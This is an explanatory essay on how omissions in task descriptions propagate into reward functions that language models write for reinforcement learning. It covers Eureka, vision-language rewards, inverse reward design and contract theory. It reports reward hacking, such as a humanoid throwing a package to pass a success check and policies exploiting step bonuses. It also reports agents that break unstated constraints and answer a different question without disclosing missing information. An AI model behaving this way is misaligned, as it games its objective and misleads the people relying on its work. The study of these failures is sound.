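# How gaps in a task description carry over into rewards written by language models

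## From a sentence to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, often a robot's controller, by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the program to raise the scores. For decades people wrote this formula by hand. Since 2023 many researchers have used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write it. A person describes in a sentence or two what the robot should do, and the model writes the reward function.

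The task description is the text a person types. The intent is everything that person wants from the robot, stated or not, and it always includes more than the text. Someone who asks for a cup of tea, for example, also wants it not to be spilled. For each unstated requirement, the language model either adds something to the reward or leaves it out, and the robot then learns only from the reward.

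### The basic terms

The state of the robot and its surroundings includes joint angles, speeds, and the position of the cup. At each step, the agent (the program in training) takes an action, the state changes, and the reward function returns one number. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

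Writing a good reward is hard even for specialists. A robot arm that is rewarded only when the door is open learns very little, because random movements almost never open it. Designers therefore add partial credit for reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling, and they have to choose a weight for each term. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% reported that their rewards were suboptimal.

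### How Eureka works

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to take over this work. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats Eureka as the standard example of a language model writing rewards.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on a public benchmark of simulated tasks. One task has the description "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". Where they could, they took these descriptions from the benchmark, whose makers had written them. The benchmark's makers also wrote the environment code, which simulates the robot, and the fitness function, a separate score for comparing trained policies. For the humanoid, the fitness function measures how much ground the robot gains at each step. Ma and colleagues wrote the prompts, the fixed instructions that GPT-4 receives with every task. The prompts tell GPT-4 to act as a reward engineer, ask for Python code that lists each component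 of the reward separately, and give formatting tips. They don't mention safety or natural-looking movement.

Eureka removes the benchmark's own reward from the environment code and passes GPT-4 the part that computes the robot's observations, so that the model has a list of usable variables. The prompt forbids any others. That rule keeps the code runnable, but it also means the reward cannot account for anything the simulator does not track, such as scuff marks on the floor, however clearly someone describes it.

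GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate reward functions, each independently of the others. Some crash, though in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains a separate policy with each working candidate, using the same learning algorithm and settings, and scores the policies with the fitness function. It keeps the best-scoring candidate and sends GPT-4 a text summary with the value of each reward component at intervals during training, the fitness scores, and some generic advice, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes. GPT-4 responds with 16 revisions of that candidate. Each run has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, so they selected the final reward function from up to 400 candidates.

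In one published round for the humanoid, GPT-4 started from a reward with terms for forward speed and upright posture. The summary showed the posture term stuck at about 3.3 throughout training. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a third that penalises energy use, and the best fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The description specifies only speed. The posture and energy terms are defaults, meaning terms the model adds to the reward where the description leaves something open, and here they look sensible enough.

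Across 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83%, as measured by the fitness function F. Let A(R) be the policy produced by training under reward R. Eureka searches for the R that maximizes F(A(R)), an expression that does not include the task description. The description influences what GPT-4 proposes, but F alone determines which rewards are kept. The description and F will mostly agree when the same people wrote both, but someone with a new robot and a new task may have no F, or a poor one. Ma and colleagues concede that F may not match human intent, and they ran a small study that replaced it with written human feedback.

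Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the instruction told a humanoid to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package but still passed the benchmark's success check, which covers only whether the goal was reached. The instruction explicitly required contact, but the search lost that requirement because the score did not measure it. The paper's own system replaces the score with a vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text), which rates videos of each policy against the instruction.

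The procedure is still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) fits 14 published methods into one framework built around this loop. One of them, DrEureka, adds a request for safe behaviour to the description. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs Eureka's loop as a baseline, but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra and uses only two rounds of two candidates each.

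### Scoring images instead of writing code

The other route from text to reward scores images directly against the description, without a reward program. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP, a model that turns sentences and images into vectors so that matching pairs point in similar directions. The reward at any moment is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current camera image and the vector for the description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With a single phrase per task, the simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, but it never managed to cross its arms.

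Nobody can inspect the individual terms of such a reward. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the reward will be wrong if the text does not contain enough information about what the human intends. Many newer models of this kind learn from recordings of robots succeeding and failing. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods and cite a real-robot test in which learned reward models gave too much credit to behaviour that was unsafe or only looked like the task. The benchmark in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests a separate concern, the effect of wording, by keeping the robot's recorded movement fixed, paraphrasing the goal, and measuring how much the score changes.

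Code and image scores both count as generated rewards in what follows, since in both cases a pretrained model supplies whatever the description lacks.

### One description, many rewards

A fair reader would accept many different reward functions as implementations of the same task description. For the running humanoid, these include speed alone, speed plus posture, and speed plus posture minus energy, each with many different weights. The description is underspecified if the person who wrote it, watching the trained robots, would accept some of these functions and reject others. Eureka returns one of them. The function's code shows the terms it includes, and GPT-4's replies often explain them, but neither lists the terms that were left out.

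In practice, a wide range of rewards can fit the same task description. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the human-written ones for the same tasks, step by step through training, and found mostly weak correlations. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, one generated reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the human one and still did far better on the fitness function. Two quite different formulas can lead to the same best policy, so a low correlation is not a problem by itself. It becomes a problem when rewards that fit the same description produce behaviour that the person who wrote it would tell apart.

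*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a different kind of spread, among eight rewards that a language model wrote from one description of a button-pressing task. All eight passed the check before training, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Most of that spread probably reflects how easily a policy learns from each formula, since the eight are unlikely to embody different ideas of what pressing a button is.

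Descriptions fall short in different ways. Suppose, for example, that someone tells a household robot to "bring the cup quickly and safely".

The cup is full, but the sentence doesn't mention spilling. This is an omission, meaning that the person who wrote the description has a requirement it doesn't mention. "Stay away", an example from *Masked IRL* (2025), omits what to stay away from. The glossary of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has another example, perhaps an unintended one. The objective is to hold a cube at a target height for two seconds, but the description given to the model is "Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker", which leaves out the two seconds. The benchmark score in the same example counts two-second holds, so a search that uses the score could recover the requirement. Without the score, the model would have to guess it.

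"Safely" does appear in the sentence, but it is vague because it has no agreed measurement. It could mean a speed limit near people, a cap on grip force or a minimum distance from the edge of the table. A reward function must specify one or more of these in definite units. "Quickly" is less of a problem because seconds are an obvious measure.

Even if both words had exact measures, the sentence would still be missing a trade-off, the rate at which the robot may exchange speed for safety. Lee and colleagues point out that a single number has to encode several objectives that often compete. If the robot loses 1 point per second and 5 per collision, it will accept a collision whenever that saves more than five seconds. With a penalty of 500 per collision, it will cross the kitchen very slowly. Both rewards are consistent with the sentence. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026)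 propose an experiment in which the instruction changes midway to "safety is now paramount", and they set the target reward at 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Another reader could take "paramount" to mean a safety weight of 0.99.

Of these gaps, an omission is the hardest to notice, because there is no word on the page to query.

### Gaps and bugs

An underspecified description is a different fault from an error in the code that implements a clear one, although both can occur in the same line. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the task is to make a simulated robot hand spin an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but above the threshold speed of 5, the penalty shrinks as the speed increases. The formula is e^(−10(v−5)), where v is the speed, so the penalty is about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and practically zero at 6.

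This is a bug, and anyone can find it by comparing the code with GPT-4's explanation, which describes a penalty for large angular velocities. The fitness score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. The task description doesn't specify whether the reward should penalise fast spinning at all, so proofreading can't settle that question. Neither can the automatic screening for coding errors that some later methods run before training.

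### Two views of the gap

Su and colleagues think that language models make the gap much less of a problem. Their paper is about teams of agents, but the argument is general. They write that language preserves intent, while turning it into a formula by hand loses content. For example, "collaborate efficiently" implies smooth handoffs and a sensible division of work, which a weighted sum drops. A language model also has knowledge of common-sense physics and social norms, so it can supply unstated requirements and may cover some that a human engineer would overlook. The humanoid's posture term fits this view well.

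The evidence for Su and colleagues' thesis is limited. They rely heavily on Eureka's results and have not run the experiments they propose. Their argument also has a gap, at least when the model writes reward code, because the robot then trains on a formula rather than the sentence. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most generated reward functions are themselves weighted sums. The loss of content that Su and colleagues object to therefore still happens, but the model now determines what is lost. They concede much of this, acknowledging that different models, or one model under different prompts, may write substantially different rewards from the same words, and that a reward can sound plausible while being wrong or unsafe.

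The opposing view is that plausible defaults hide choices that nobody consciously made. A generated reward has named components, tidy comments and reasonable-looking weights, so its reader has little reason to ask where the 5 points per collision came from. An engineer who had to pick that number would at least know that it was a choice. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, list the omission of critical details among the known weaknesses of these methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesizes that stronger reward-writing models will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Its reasoning is that descriptions usually specify what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it.

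These views can both be partly right. Defaults might suit an author nine times in ten, and the author might therefore not read the one that doesn't. Judging how far each view is right requires evidence on how often defaults match what authors would have chosen, and on whether authors notice when they don't.

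## What an omitted requirement does once a policy is trained

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses an example from earlier safety research in which an employer pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, without mentioning vases. When a vase turns up in her path, the worker walks around it, because she treats the instruction as evidence of what her employer wants and already knows a lot about employers and vases. A robot that earns a reward for every box keeps to its path and hits the vase.

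Training compares policies only by their return. A policy loses no reward for breaking the vase, and if the direct path is shorter, the policy that takes it delivers more boxes per hour and scores higher. Omitting the requirement did no harm when one person gave the task to another, but omitting it from a reward favours the wrong behaviour.

### A worked example with speed

Suppose someone asks for a fast delivery robot in a task description, and the language model writes the reward R = v, where v is the robot's speed, between 0 and 3. The person also cares about wear, noise and falls, which all get worse quickly as speed rises, but didn't mention them. Suppose a speed's value to that person is U = v − 0.2v³, using invented numbers.

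The slope of U is 1 − 0.6v², so U peaks at v = √(1/0.6), or about 1.29, where it is about 0.86. The author would choose this speed. The reward R is highest at top speed, where U = 3 − 5.4 = −2.4. The fully trained robot is therefore worse than one that stands still, which has U = 0.

| Speed v | Reward R | Value to the author U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
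| 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.40 |

Suppose training stops early, or the motors are weak, and the robot only reaches a speed of 1. The author is pleased with the result, and reasonably so, since U is already at 93% of its maximum. Up to 1.29, every change that raises R also raises U, so R would look like a perfect reward in a comparison of slow policies. The problem appears when better training or a stronger robot takes the speed past 1.29, even though the reward is the same. A fitness function that measures only speed, like the one for Eureka's humanoid, would not reveal it.

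*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) more strongly either helps throughout, hurts throughout, or helps up to a single point and then hurts. The paper calls that point the hacking threshold.

### When the damage is guaranteed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied when this must happen, whereas an invented example shows only that it can. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person values, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for resources, which the model represents with a function C that increases with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the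 robot maximizes that reward.

The paper's first theorem is that if the state settles down at all, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the reward does include. That would raise the reward, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

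The speed example fits this model, and it shows that the harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can fall. Call the missing attribute the robot's condition, m, and suppose that running at speed v forces m down to −0.2v³ or below. The author values U = v + m, but the reward contains only v. If the floor for m is −5.4, the robot runs at 3, m sits exactly on its floor, and U is −2.4. If a cut-out switch instead keeps m from ever falling below −1, the robot's top speed is 1.71 and U is 0.71, close to the best possible 0.86.

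The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that for every level of value u, however bad, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or somewhere worse than u. Optimising any incomplete reward then eventually brings value down to u or lower, as long as a missing attribute has a low enough minimum, but this is not guaranteed without compactness.

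Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that has four valued attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The reward covers revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Rewarding each of the other pairs also ended in a loss.

### Which conditions hold for robots

Nearly every reward leaves something out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what counts in a drive: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Few one-sentence descriptions cover half of these.

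It is less certain that omitted requirements compete with rewarded ones for resources. A humanoid that falls over stops gaining ground, so a reward for speed alone already favours some balance. The theorem matters for requirements that a robot can meet only by giving up some reward, such as quiet footsteps or cool motors. One robot learned a dragging gait without a safety clause (added text asking for safe behaviour), which suggests that decent posture can be such a requirement.

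The theorems also describe the limit of endless optimisation, whereas real training stops after a finite time. They do not show how soon value starts to fall.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when minimum levels of each good prevent a loss. In his example, happiness x and beauty y have a total value of x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that began at (3, 3) but a small gain for one that began at (2, 2), although compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, and training can still cause harm when the harm is limited. For example, a robot can be trained into spilling a cup of tea every time, even though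 a spilled cup is only so bad.

Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the reward is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, fully optimising the reward leaves things worse than doing nothing. This seems the more useful version for someone writing a task description because it gives them a question they can answer, such as whether any delivery time could make up for losing all the tea, though it still helps only with requirements they think of.

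Listing every requirement would not be enough either, because a missing trade-off between requirements can do as much damage as an omission. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study rewards that rise with every attribute the person values but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant agent's reward increases with both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such rewards, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. More generally, some reward of this kind leads to a bad outcome whenever a bad outcome is among the efficient states, those where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such rewards exist, not how often training would produce one.

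Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot holds all the missing attributes constant, a suitably chosen reward produces real gains. Alternatively, a person can keep changing the reward as the most important attributes change, provided the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure attributes they omitted because those were hard to measure. The objection is stronger when the author forgot the requirement.

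### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tried to give a robot something like the box carrier's attitude. Their robot treats its reward, which the designer wrote with a particular environment in mind, as evidence about what the designer wants.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect to use them. Let w̃ be the weights in the written reward, w* the weights that would express what the designer really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The probability of her writing w̃ is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

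P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

The left-hand side is the posterior, a probability for each possible true reward given the written one and its environment.

In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design*, Alice designs a reward for a robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. She wants it to be quick and to keep off the grass, and it doesn't occur to her that there might be lava. Her map has none, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward is therefore no evidence about the right weight for lava, and the posterior over the true reward stays as uncertain about that weight as before.

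The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight across the lava. The inverse-reward-design robot samples many possible rewards from the posterior and picks a route that scores well even under the worst of them. Some of those rewards penalize lava heavily, so it goes around. The worst-case rule is essential because planning for the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. In a harder test, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw numbers for each square. It still avoided lava more often than the literal robot, but it did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for something familiar.

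The speed example works the same way. Suppose the author had only ever seen robots with a top speed of 1. On those robots, R = v and U = v − 0.2v³ both lead to a speed of 1, so the author's choice of R is no reason to rule out U. A faster robot that considered only these two candidates and planned for whichever gave the lower value would settle at a speed of 1.29.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Their method requires the true reward to be among the candidates, or close to one, and it has to solve a planning problem many times. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one posterior.

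A task description could be read in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all the apples are red, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) extends this kind of inference to instructions and to descriptions of what is rewarding.

On this reading, the meaning of an omission depends on the situation the author had in mind. "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" was written for a simulated robot with nobody nearby, so leaving out collisions with people is no sign that the author would accept them. If the author had been writing for a robot in a crowded corridor, the omission would be slightly more informative, though most people would still think it too obvious to say that the robot shouldn't hit anyone.

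A system that read descriptions this way would need information about which setting the author had in mind. It would also have to produce a range of rewards instead of one, and the robot would have to slow down or ask wherever those rewards differed. Eureka's 16 candidates are a bit like such a range, but keeping only the best scorer discards any differences between them. The 16 drafts also aren't a proper posterior, since they all come from one model. If none of them penalises spilling, that may only reflect the same oversight repeated 16 times. Methods that combine text with demonstrations add evidence from outside the text.

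### Gaps in contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. A complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one because people fail to foresee events, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that designers should routinely expect this.

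Contracts with gaps still work because law and custom supply implied terms. The box carrier's contract never mentions vases, but if she breaks one she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as common sense about what the community will punish, and it changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, she should probably let the vase break, though perhaps not if the patients believe it is sacred.

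In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) provide encouraging evidence that a language model's defaults could serve as implied terms. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models were almost perfect on commercially normal terms but right about 60% of the time on unusual ones. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

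If that carries over to rewards, defaults should work well for ordinary requirements and less well for unusual ones. A one-sentence description also contains far less text to infer from than a contract does.

A more serious difference is that Arbel and Hoffman gave their readers a scenario that would trigger the missing clause, which showed them where the gap was. A model writing a reward has to find the gap itself. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts from scratch and left out contingencies they could have included. Negotiation is a different task, but it is closer to reward writing because the agents also had to find the gaps themselves.

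The comparison with courts also fails on timing. A court fills a gap after the vase has appeared and the facts are known, and the worker can reconsider on the spot, but a default enters the reward before training and stays fixed. Human designers already run into this problem. Of the 19 driving papers Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 had rewards with built-in hints about how to drive. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

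*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) considers public guidelines and constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to revise its answers according to written principles, as ways to fill gaps. Both might well improve the defaults of the model that writes the reward, but the robot's policy, once trained, has no access to the guidelines or principles.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from economics that it can be better to weaken the incentive for a measurable task when other important tasks are hard to measure. For instance, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to teach to the test. This works because teachers have other reasons to teach well. The speed robot has no motive besides its reward, so halving that reward to 0.5v leaves its best speed at 3.

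Finally, a gap in a contract usually comes to light because somebody complains. Both sides can then argue about what the missing term should be, and Arbel and Hoffman want models' predictions to be open to challenge in court like any other evidence. A default in a reward function involves no such dispute, and the function's author may never learn that the default filled a gap.

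## How language models fill in what a description leaves out

If a language model fills a gap in a description with a default and the author doesn't know, the author is relying on that default to be right. Whether it is right depends on where the model got it and how ordinary the missing requirement is.

### Where defaults come from

Language models are first trained on text that includes descriptions of how people and animals move, so a model writing a reward for a running humanoid can include upright posture even if the task description doesn't mention it. This knowledge is mostly verbal. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) observed that language models describe complex movements well in ordinary English but struggle to output motor commands, which are rare in their training text.

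The training text almost certainly includes reward functions that researchers have published. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the standard reward for simulated runners: forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a deduction for control effort. GPT-4's reward for Eureka's humanoid has nearly the same parts (speed, posture and energy use). GPT-4 may therefore have followed a convention among reward designers rather than worked out what the description's author wanted, although we can't tell from the code alone. The convention is sensible, but it developed in simulators, where noise disturbs no one and motors don't wear out.

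Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. This post-training gives the model habits that appear without any instruction, such as opening with a short summary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *What Prompts Don't Say* that post-training is why models so often meet formatting requirements that nobody stated. These habits can change between versions of a model because developers repeat post-training for each one.

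The people who build a reward-writing system add their own defaults. In their prompt, Yu and colleagues tell GPT-4 that their robot dog stands about 0.3 metres high and instruct GPT-4 to use its best judgement for any value it is unsure about. Someone who only types in a task doesn't see either line.

### How often defaults meet the requirement

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. The tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they collected 20 requirements from prompts in public use, brainstorming by GPT-4o, and smaller models' mistakes. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators thought it important.

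Each test prompt stated only 10 of a task's 20 requirements. Yang and colleagues rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in exactly half of the prompts. A Python script or a second language model then checked each output against all 20. A human reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

The models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Omitting a requirement lowered average accuracy by 22.6%, and by 93.1% in the worst case. For 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, prompt and model, the outputs still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

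| Kind of requirement | Number of the 60 | Cases met at 98% or better when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 36 | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 24 | 22.9% |
| From existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| From smaller models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5% |

A conditional requirement applies only to some inputs. For example, travel advice should mention visas only when the trip crosses a border. The 22.9% figure probably overstates how well the models did, because the checker counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. The format figure rests on five requirements, so it is less reliable than it looks. The rate in the last row is low partly because those requirements started out as things that models get wrong.

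Developers also seem to spend many of their words on requirements that models would have met anyway, judging by the 65.2% for existing prompts.

The models' defaults also varied from prompt to prompt. Accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. Some of this spread came from requirements that conflict with each other. When Yang and colleagues removed those, the standard deviation fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but stayed above 7% for unstated ones.

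In a comparison of successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that are easy to skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no reason to check whether the new version met it.

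Yang and colleagues also calculate how many outputs a developer must read to discover an omission. Let p be the probability that the requirement applies to an output, that the output violates it, and that the developer notices. Seeing at least one violation with 95% probability takes

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

outputs. A requirement that applies to a fifth of inputs and fails half the time, with every failure noticed, has p = 0.1 and needs 29 outputs. Now suppose a robot meets a person in 1% of its runs and brushes against them in half of those. Then p is 0.005, and the author would have to watch 598 runs.

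Stating every requirement in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 requirements together. An automatic search for the best subset of requirements to state improved Llama 3.3's accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements the model already met.

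The 41.1% figure does not apply to language models in general. Yang and colleagues got 25.1% on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning. All five tasks also involve writing for a human reader, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Newer models, acting as agents

Later studies test agents, meaning models that carry out a task with software tools. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios in which a request looks simple but a good solution must meet an unstated requirement, such as respecting a privacy boundary or avoiding the risk of a catastrophe. The agent could discover each requirement by exploring its simulated surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

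In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. They removed or blurred the goal, the context, or the constraints on what the agent may do, one at a time, in 48 computer tasks. They then scored every run against the full original task for completion and compliance with the constraints.

| What the agent received | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
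|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because the work doesn't get done. Without the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks, but every finished task broke a rule. According to Lee and colleagues, policies trained on generated rewards often fail in the same way.

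The 4.7% needs careful interpretation because many of Huang and colleagues' constraints are local rules, such as which profile or credentials an agent may open, and the test environment deliberately included tools that break them. A careful human newcomer might break some of these rules too. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's constraints were discoverable, and the best model they tested met them about half the time. Most of what people leave out of a task description probably lies between these two cases.

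Agents also tend not to say when they have filled a gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) warns that research agents can respond to an underspecified question with a well-cited answer to a different one, usually without indicating that information was missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which covers server maintenance, unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong system. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

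### Defaults in reward code

When language models write rewards, as when they write text, they probably fill in requirements that nearly always apply more reliably than those that apply only sometimes. An energy penalty suits almost any moving robot, much as an opening summary suits almost any explanation. Slowing down near a child matters only in some runs, like the visa warning. The defaults should also depend on the model version, as they do in text. Researchers who replace GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra in Eureka's loop also replace its defaults, and the task description won't show the change.

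The percentages don't carry over to rewards. A travel plan either mentions visas or it doesn't, whereas a reward can include the right term but give it too little weight to matter. An omission in a text affects only that text, but when a reward omits a requirement, training favors behavior that ignores the requirement whenever doing so increases the reward. Post-training on what people like to read is also probably a poor guide to how people want a robot to behave.

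Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write code that added reward terms for agents in simple grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra terms and 58.3% of the time with Haiku's first attempts. In another world, where the agent has to get past lava, Haiku's terms lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

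The first of two recurring mistakes was to reward small steps too heavily. One reward gave 0.02 points for every move forward, so 50 moves added up to a full point, the most the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The task description didn't specify how much a move should be worth relative to finishing, and Haiku's default was poor.

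Haiku's second mistake was to get facts about the program wrong. It mixed up the numbers that stand for actions, or used data fields that the documentation didn't list. A model can't get these facts from general knowledge, because they are true of only one program. The errors disappeared once the prompt described every action and field.

Results also varied widely between rewards written from the same prompt. In the key-and-door world, Wang and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in success to differences between the rewards and almost none to chance in training. This estimate is rough, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

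### Why agreement between samples is weak evidence

If drafts vary this much, one way to check a description is to have the model answer it several times and compare the results. Several systems for writing ordinary code already do this and treat disagreement as a sign that the description was unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether unclear descriptions produce disagreement in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

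Richter and Papadakis used three collections of programming problems, two of which came with an underspecified version. The third, MBPP, has 378 short Python problems and came with an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote up to 25 programs for each description. Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the same test inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if all their outputs matched. They call it semantic collapse when all the sampled programs agree.

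Underspecification increased disagreement between samples on average. Inconsistency, measured as the chance that two samples behave differently on a random test input, rose 2.79-fold. On a large share of tasks, however, disagreement did not increase. The table gives the share of incomplete MBPP descriptions on which all samples still agreed.

| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
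| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.0% | 56.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.1% | 50.3% | 43.4% |

The samples often agreed on the wrong program. With ten samples from GPT-4.1-mini, this happened on 32.3% of the incomplete descriptions and 11.1% of the originals. In one original problem, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer under the benchmark's tests was the largest whole number.

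Agreement among samples is weak evidence that a description is complete. GPT-4.1-mini's ten samples agree on 56.1% of incomplete descriptions. Suppose half of all descriptions are incomplete and, generously, that ten samples always agree when a description is complete. Ten agreeing samples then lower the probability that the description is incomplete only from 50% to 0.561 / (0.561 + 1), or 36%.

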